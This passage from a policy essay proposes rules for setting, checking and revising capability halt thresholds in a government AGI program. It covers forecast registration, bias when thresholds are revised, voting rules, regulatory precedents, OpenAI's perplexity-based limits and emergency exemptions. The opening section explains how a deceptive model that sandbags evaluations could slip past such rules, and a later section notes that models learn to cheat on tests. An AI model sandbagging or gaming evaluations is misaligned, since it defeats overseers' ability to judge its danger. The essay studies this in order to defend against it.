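This rule won't catch a deceptive model if smaller models have also been sandbagging, because predictions based on their scores will be too low. Builders could cause the same problem by predicting low scores. The technical body should therefore register its own prediction beside theirs, using evidence that is harder to fake, such as computing power and performance on tasks where a model has no obvious reason to hold back. The rule will also waste some time, because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons.

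Predictions can also underestimate AI. Before METR's findings at Anthropic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ARC Prize expected models to need more moves than people even in games they could solve, but Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96 percent of the levels. Neither failure discredits the forecasters, who stated their expectations clearly enough for others to see that they were wrong.

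Training should pause when a score exceeds its predicted range, even if it is below the halt threshold. The halt threshold may still be sound, but the builders no longer understand how fast the model is improving, which they need to know to schedule the next test. Before training resumes, the body should recalculate the reporting threshold with a shorter doubling time or order more frequent tests.

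Builders could avoid such pauses by registering ranges too wide to miss. The body can check for this over time. If each range really has an 80 percent chance of containing the result, the chance that 20 independent ranges all do is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent, so a perfect record would be suspicious. A second rule discourages wide ranges immediately by requiring builders to have a safety case before they start training if the top of the range is above the halt threshold. The safety case must cover capabilities up to the top of the range.

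Because forecasts are uncertain, this second rule would apply even to some runs with central forecasts well below the threshold. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. That is a factor of about 2.2 in each direction for an existing model, and the range for an untrained model should be at least as wide. With a halt threshold of 160 hours, any run with a central forecast above about 74 hours would then need a safety case before it began.

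## Revising thresholds while the program runs

A registered entry governs one training run, but a program that lasts for years will train many models, and some of its initial thresholds will turn out to be wrong.

A threshold may need revising because the threat has changed. In the earlier example of a mass-casualty attack, if new intelligence indicated that an attempt was twice as likely, the permitted success rate would halve and the capability threshold would have to fall. If the country stockpiled a vaccine against the pathogen, the same ability would do less harm and the threshold could rise.

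Tests also need replacing when models learn to cheat on them or specialists find errors in the answers. Replacing a test can raise a threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose a correction cuts every model's time horizon by 20 percent. If the halt threshold stays at 160 hours, training won't stop until a model reaches the equivalent of 200 hours on the old test. The technical body should run both versions on the same models and lower the threshold to 128 hours, so that the same models cross it as before, unless separate evidence shows that the danger starts at a higher capability level.

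Builders will also ask for a higher threshold because their safeguards have improved. This is usually a bad reason, because they already get credit for those safeguards in the safety case. If the body also raised the threshold, it would count the safeguards twice. The next model could then become much more capable before anyone had to check that the safeguards still worked on it.

### How honest revision drifts

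Suppose that danger begins at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, but nobody knows this. Researchers estimate the level in a series of unbiased studies, each with a standard deviation of 10. The first estimate sets the threshold, and the program then adopts a new estimate only if it is higher than the current threshold.

After n studies the threshold is simply the highest of n results. On average that is

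60 + 10 × m(n),

where m(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. Adopting only lower results gives the mirror image.

| Revisions | Only rises adopted | All studies pooled | Only cuts adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 65.6 | 60 | 54.4 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 60 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 60 | 49.7 |

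Suppose four independent studies are each equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the true danger level. If the first sets the threshold and the program adopts later results only when they raise it, the threshold ends up too low only if all four studies are too low. After the three later studies, the chance that it is too high is therefore 1 − (1/2)^4, or about 94 percent. This can happen without anyone lying, and each revision could cite a real study. A program can easily fall into this pattern, because builders ask for a new study when a threshold blocks them, then call a higher result a correction and a lower one inconclusive.

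Pooling, or averaging all four studies, removes the bias and cuts the typical error from 10 to 5. But an unbiased estimate is still too high half the time, so the body should subtract a safety margin. Subtracting 8.2 points (1.645 times the typical error) leaves a 5 percent chance that the threshold is too high and gives an average threshold of 51.8. Adopting only cuts gives a lower average, 49.7, and a slightly higher chance of exceeding the danger level, about 6 percent. Pooling with a margin therefore allows the program more capability and protects the public slightly better. The gap between the average thresholds grows with more studies. After ten, the pooled threshold averages 54.8 with the same 5 percent risk, while the cuts-only threshold has fallen to 44.6.

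### Rules for revising

Because studies differ in quality, the usual way to pool them is to weight each one by the inverse of its squared error. If an old study with an error of 10 gave 60, and a new one with an error of 5 gives 70, the new one counts four times as much and the pooled estimate is 68. Good new evidence can therefore still move a threshold a long way. But whoever states the error controls the weight, so the technical body should assign weights before it sees the results. It should also list each study when it starts, because otherwise the builders could abandon a study without reporting it, and the pool would omit it. The body should drop old studies only if the threat they measured has changed.

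Reviews that could raise a threshold should take place on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, so that the builders can't choose when to stop counting evidence. If they have two new studies and can choose whether the review counts one or both, picking the better cutoff shifts the result in their favor by 1.6 points on average, even if the review pools every study up to that cutoff.

No threshold should rise during a run. If the builders find a fault in a test mid-run, they can explain it in their safety case, and the body can correct the threshold for later runs. A run that starts from the halted model's weights should count as the same run, or the builders could escape the rule by registering the old model under a new name.

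An increase in a threshold should also take effect only after a delay, say 90 days, with written reasons filed on the first day. The delay gives legislators and outside scientists time to object, and makes an increase less useful for getting one particular model past the threshold. If ability doubles every four months, 90 days is about three-quarters of a doubling, so a threshold set too low by mistake could hold the program back considerably. A builder with a strong safety case can continue without waiting for the increase, which limits the lost progress.

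A cut to a threshold should take effect at once, even during a training run. Thresholds exist to protect the public, so builders are not entitled to keep the one they started under, though they will complain about the change. Because a hasty cut may be wrong, the body should pool the study behind it with all the other evidence at the next fixed review, and restore the old threshold if the evidence supports it.

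The charter requires four of the body's five votes to raise a threshold and three to lower one. To illustrate the effect of requiring a fourth vote, suppose each member votes independently, with a 30 percent chance of supporting a mistaken proposal and an 80 percent chance of supporting a sound one.

| Votes needed | Mistaken rise passes | Sound rise passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 94% |
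| Four of five | 3% | 74% |

Requiring a fourth vote stops most mistakes but also blocks about a quarter of the good proposals. Members who read the same papers and share the same outlook will make the same mistakes, so the rule protects less than this suggests. Repeated submissions weaken it further, because a mistaken proposal that the builders submit five times has a 14 percent chance of passing at least once, nearly as high as under a simple majority. The body should therefore refuse to hear the same proposal again without new evidence. No voting rule helps if the members see only the studies that favor raising the threshold.

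### Fixed reviews in practice

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants every five years. Staff gather the research into one assessment, and a committee of seven outside scientists comments on it. The EPA's administrator then makes the decision and must explain any departure from the committee's advice. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. A similar rule for an AGI program would forbid its technical body to cite a rival's progress when setting thresholds.

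These reviews have moved limits in both directions. In 1979 the EPA loosened its one-hour limit for ozone from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million. It later adopted an eight-hour limit, which it tightened in 2008 and 2015. The annual limit for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic meter in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. In 2006 the agency had kept the fine-particle limit at 15 although its advisers wanted a lower one. A federal appeals court sent that decision back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained it.

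The deadlines worked less well. The EPA has often missed them, and campaigners have had to sue to get a review finished. Nobody outside a secret AGI program would know enough to sue, so the statute needs to block the program automatically from registering a new run if the body misses a review date. New administrations also dismissed the whole advisory committee in 2021 and 2025. In November 2025 the EPA tried to remove its own 2024 limit for fine particles without holding another review. It asked a court to strike down the limit, arguing that the previous administration had skipped parts of the required review.

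The act also requires that, if the EPA relaxes one of these limits, areas that had not met the old limit keep controls at least as strict as before. Likewise, a model that crossed the old halt threshold should remain subject to every duty the crossing triggered, even after the threshold rises.

### Laws that forbid loosening

Some American laws go further and prohibit most loosening. Since 1987 the Clean Water Act has generally barred regulators from renewing a factory's discharge permit with weaker limits than the last one. Exceptions include major changes to the plant and new information that would have justified a weaker limit originally, but revised test methods do not count as new information. An AI rule could copy that exclusion, so that lower scores from a new test harness would not by themselves justify a higher threshold.

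The federal law on appliance efficiency is stricter still, because it forbids the Energy Department to amend a standard to let a product use more energy. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Bush administration postponed the rule and then replaced the 13 with a 12. In 2004 a federal appeals court restored the 13, ruling that the ban on weakening a standard applied as soon as the department published the stricter one.

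A rule against raising thresholds has to cover definitions and scoring methods as well, because the builders of an AGI program could otherwise get around it by redefining "model", "run" or "task". The Energy Department did this with showerheads in 2020. The law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons a minute and bars the department from weakening that limit. The department redefined "showerhead" so that each nozzle in a multi-nozzle fixture counted separately, and argued that it had not weakened the standard because the limit was still 2.5 gallons. The next administration reversed the change, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the department to undo the reversal.

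One-way rules cause problems even when nobody evades them. As the calculation showed, a threshold that can only fall will keep falling because of errors in the studies. Regulators who know they can never reverse a cut may also hesitate to make one on early evidence, which is when it would do the most good. The Delaney Clause had a related fault, since it became stricter whenever chemistry improved. An AGI program's procedure should make raising a threshold slower and harder than lowering it, but still possible.

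Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Governments could change both thresholds after the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties, so that the treaty stays flexible. An Executive Council that would begin with the United States and China would govern the treaty.

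The thresholds are low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and a threshold set too high could be catastrophic. Making them easy to amend helps when better algorithms make it urgent to lower them, but it makes them just as easy to raise. If both powers must consent, each can block an increase that would help its rival. A national program has no internal rival to block increases, so it has to rely on voting rules and delays.

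### Better science or drift: the reactor-vessel limits

Neutrons from a nuclear reactor's core slowly make the steel of its pressure vessel brittle. If an accident then floods a hot vessel with cold emergency water while it is still under pressure, the steel could crack all the way through, and a plant has no backup for the vessel. Engineers track the danger with a reference temperature that marks the change from brittle to tough steel and rises as the vessel ages.

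In 1985 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set a limit of 270°F for the vessel's plates and lengthwise welds, and 300°F for the welds around its circumference. In 2010 it added an alternative rule that plant owners could choose, with a limit of up to 356°F for plates. By then many owners wanted to run their plants 20 years beyond the original 40-year licenses, and a few expected to reach the old limits.

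A 2011 Associated Press investigation presented this as part of a pattern of weakening safety standards to keep old plants open. It traced the limit's rise from 200°F to 300°F and then to 356°F, 78 percent above the original. The direction and timing do look like drift, but the percentage means little because zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary; in Celsius, the same change is 93 percent. Gregory Lewis makes a similar point about AI in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026). Time horizons appear to rise exponentially while another index of ability rises in almost a straight line, and he argues that neither scale really measures capability. An auditor should therefore ask how much the risk has grown, since the percentage by which a threshold moved depends on the scale.

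The NRC has a good answer to that question. Its analysts in the 1980s had little data and made pessimistic assumptions about flaws in the steel. Later researchers examined material from real vessels and modelled the accidents in more detail. The commission also tightened the risk limit behind the rule, from the 5 in a million yearly chance of a crack through the vessel wall accepted in its 1980s guidance to 1 in a million. The new limit for lengthwise welds was almost the same as the old one, and was lower for thick vessels. Owners who choose the new rule also have to inspect their vessels for flaws and check that the steel is aging as predicted.

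Critics can reply that the lower risk figure comes from a model that nobody can test by breaking working vessels. They can also object that the new rule is optional, so each plant can use whichever rule, old or new, lets it run longer. This is the selective adoption from the calculation above, even if both rules are sound.

The central change looks more like better science than drift, because the tolerable risk fell and the new analysis made predictions that inspectors could check. The optional part deserves more suspicion. An AGI program would find it harder to make the NRC's case, because metallurgists can measure how brittle steel is, while nobody has a comparably reliable test of how close a model is to causing a disaster.

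### Auditing a proposed rise

The legislature's auditor, or anyone else judging a proposal to raise a threshold, can ask the following questions.

1. Has the tolerable risk stayed the same or fallen? If it has risen, the decision belongs to the legislature, whatever the technical evidence.
2. Does the file include every study started since the last review, including the ones that researchers abandoned?
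3. Who asked for the review, and how close was the nearest model at the time?
4. Do the models already tested fall on the same side of the new threshold? If any change sides, what evidence about harm explains it?
5. Did the new method lower any threshold, or did it only raise them?
6. Has someone outside the program reproduced the main result?
7. What does the new analysis predict that inspectors could find to be false, and who will check?
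8. Do the builders also rely on the same safeguards in a safety case?
9. How far has the threshold moved since the first entry in the register, counting changes to tests and definitions?

A wrong answer to either of the first two questions should be enough to reject the change. The others call for judgement. Raising a threshold when a model is close to it may still be correct, since that is when people examine the test most closely, but it needs stronger evidence. The last question matters because several small changes can each pass an audit even if their combined effect would fail it.

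### OpenAI's evolving limits

In a post on November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry adopt "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote the post, according to Anews. The limits could change as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases "and as human capabilities grow". Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

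The requirement to demonstrate safeguards resembles a safety case and leaves the threshold unchanged. The evolving limits are a weaker idea, because both reasons given for changing them are reasons to raise them, and OpenAI gives no rule for lowering a limit after a failure. Confidence is also a poor reason to raise a limit. It can grow simply because nothing terrible has happened yet, as it did among the engineers who watched the space shuttle's O-rings erode. The reference to human capabilities also leaves a loophole, because a stronger AI assistant would raise the limit on its own successor if people working with AI assistants count.

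The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. He suggested limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). His example was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A milestone is a better condition than confidence because outsiders can check whether developers have reached it. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

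Both texts would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI reports its logarithm,

L = average of −ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better, so a developer would have to stop before L fell below the limit. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. At about 0.76, Pachocki wrote, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, GPT-4 was about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely continuations, and the later model among 2.1. He expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones, so nobody can yet translate a limit on this scale into a level of risk.

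Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. As the blogger Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart, so a perplexity limit would have missed most of the progress in between. The lowest achievable score is also unknown, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger leaps in ability. This makes revision dangerous, because moving a limit by 0.01 could permit far more new ability in a later review than in an earlier one.

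Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores either, because the test set comes from its internal code, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Microsoft has published a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but it needed OpenAI's permission to use the test set, and its model happens to split text into pieces the same way.

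The proposals still have merits. OpenAI published data that helps its competitors, and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of training operations does not. A government program could use perplexity to schedule tests, adding an evaluation whenever the score falls by a set amount. The program should not define a halt threshold by perplexity alone, and it should replace "confidence" with a named milestone that the technical body certifies.

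### Thresholds for automated research

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a plan to address the danger that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up faster than people can supervise. The institute wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to draw up guidelines in advance. These would include thresholds for unacceptable risk during automated research and commitments to specific responses when a given level is reached.

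Setting thresholds early could help people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Someone who doubts that automated research will ever speed up progress much loses little by accepting a limit on very fast progress. But the threshold needs to specify how progress is measured, because measures can disagree. The institute reports that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested its Mythos models had set a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A threshold based on Anthropic's benchmarks might already have triggered a halt while one based on Epoch AI's index was still far from being reached.

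Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources away from automated research, and the institute does not recommend that the government or companies commit to following the guidelines. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues summarize the plan and say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing such research outweigh the downsides. Their caution is reasonable for private companies. A state program needs a firmer rule, because its leaders could otherwise finish the model while still considering the breach.

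The idea of moving resources is more useful. The institute would send researchers and computing power to safety work, defenses such as biosecurity, and wider use of existing AI. A government program could prepare such a plan for every halt. Officials face great pressure to raise a threshold when thousands of engineers and a data center sit idle, and giving both useful work would reduce that pressure.

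### When a rival is ahead

Suppose training has stopped at a halt threshold, and the program's director tells the president that a rival state is ahead. The director wants a higher threshold this week.

The threshold should stay where it is, because news about a rival is not evidence of how dangerous the model is. The director is asking for permission to take more risk, and the government can grant that for one run without changing the rule for every later one. Arnold and Bernardo distinguish exemptions by whether they are temporary or permanent, and by whether the applicant or a regulator decides that the conditions are met. An emergency exemption should be temporary, and a regulator should decide whether its conditions are met.

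A government that adds the limited 30-day power described alongside the charter could use the procedure below, which starts when the director files a request. The legislature can replace it at any time by passing a law.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they supply | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Program leadership | The claim about the rival, the extra training wanted and what it would achieve | No request exists |
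| Day 3 | Intelligence agencies outside the program | The probability that the rival is ahead, with written dissents | The request fails |
| Day 5 | Technical body | The added risk, with a range, and the tests needed during training | The president must use the body's highest earlier estimate; if there is none, the request fails |
| Day 7 | President | A signed decision giving both estimates, sent to cleared legislators before training resumes | Training stays stopped |
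| 30 days after approval | Nobody | The permission ends | Not applicable |

The division that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for tracking adversaries would also prepare response plans for several crises, including an adversary's development of AGI. Officials could then respond quickly because they would have settled most of the questions in advance. But the division depends on the program, so it should supply evidence to the intelligence agencies and leave the estimate to them.

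The president then has to compare two dangers. Let c be the chance that the rival really is ahead, b the amount by which more training would reduce the chance of a disastrous defeat if it is, and r the added chance that the training itself causes a disaster. If the two disasters are equally bad, the permission is worth granting only if

c × b > r.

If b is 2 percent and r is 1 percent, both invented figures, the probability that the rival is ahead has to exceed 50 percent. An agency could reverse the decision by raising its estimate of that probability from 40 to 60 percent, so the estimate should not come from people who want the model. If one disaster would be worse than the other, the president should give it more weight.

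The director also has to show that b is not close to zero. If ability doubles every four months, a rival six months ahead has about 2.8 times the program's ability. Thirty days of training at the usual pace would raise the program's ability by about 19 percent, but the rival's would rise by the same percentage, so the permission would keep the gap from widening without closing it. If that reduced the chance of defeat by only half a percentage point, the request would fail with these figures even if the rival were certainly ahead. The director might do better to ask for help securing the model against theft, building defenses or opening talks with the rival, none of which requires crossing the threshold.

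The permission should set a numerical limit on further training. For the run of 3 × 10^26 operations in the example entry, it might allow 5 percent more, or 1.5 × 10^25, and end when the program had used that amount or after 30 days, whichever came first. Funding for the extra training would lapse the same day. The technical body would test the model weekly, and any two members could still order a halt if a test showed an unexpected danger. The program could not use the resulting weights or train them further until the body accepted an ordinary safety case. If the body never accepted one, the program would have to return to the version from before the permission.

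The president should not be able to renew the permission. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president continues them, and presidents have continued the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. An expiry date is a weak limit if the person who benefits from an extension can grant it. Extending the permission, or granting a second one within a year, should require a new statute. In the United States, this rule also avoids the problem in *INS v. Chadha*, because the permission ends by law without Congress having to vote to cancel it.

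The program would have been testing at short intervals and reporting well before the halt, so its leaders would usually have had weeks to prepare the request. A president who believes the country is about to lose may still think a week too long, and if the threat came as a surprise, the procedure might do the country real harm. It would also protect against false alarms, which were common in Cold War missile estimates. Within six months of each permission, the legislature's auditor should compare the claim about the rival with what the agencies have learned since, and attach the result to any later request from the same leaders.
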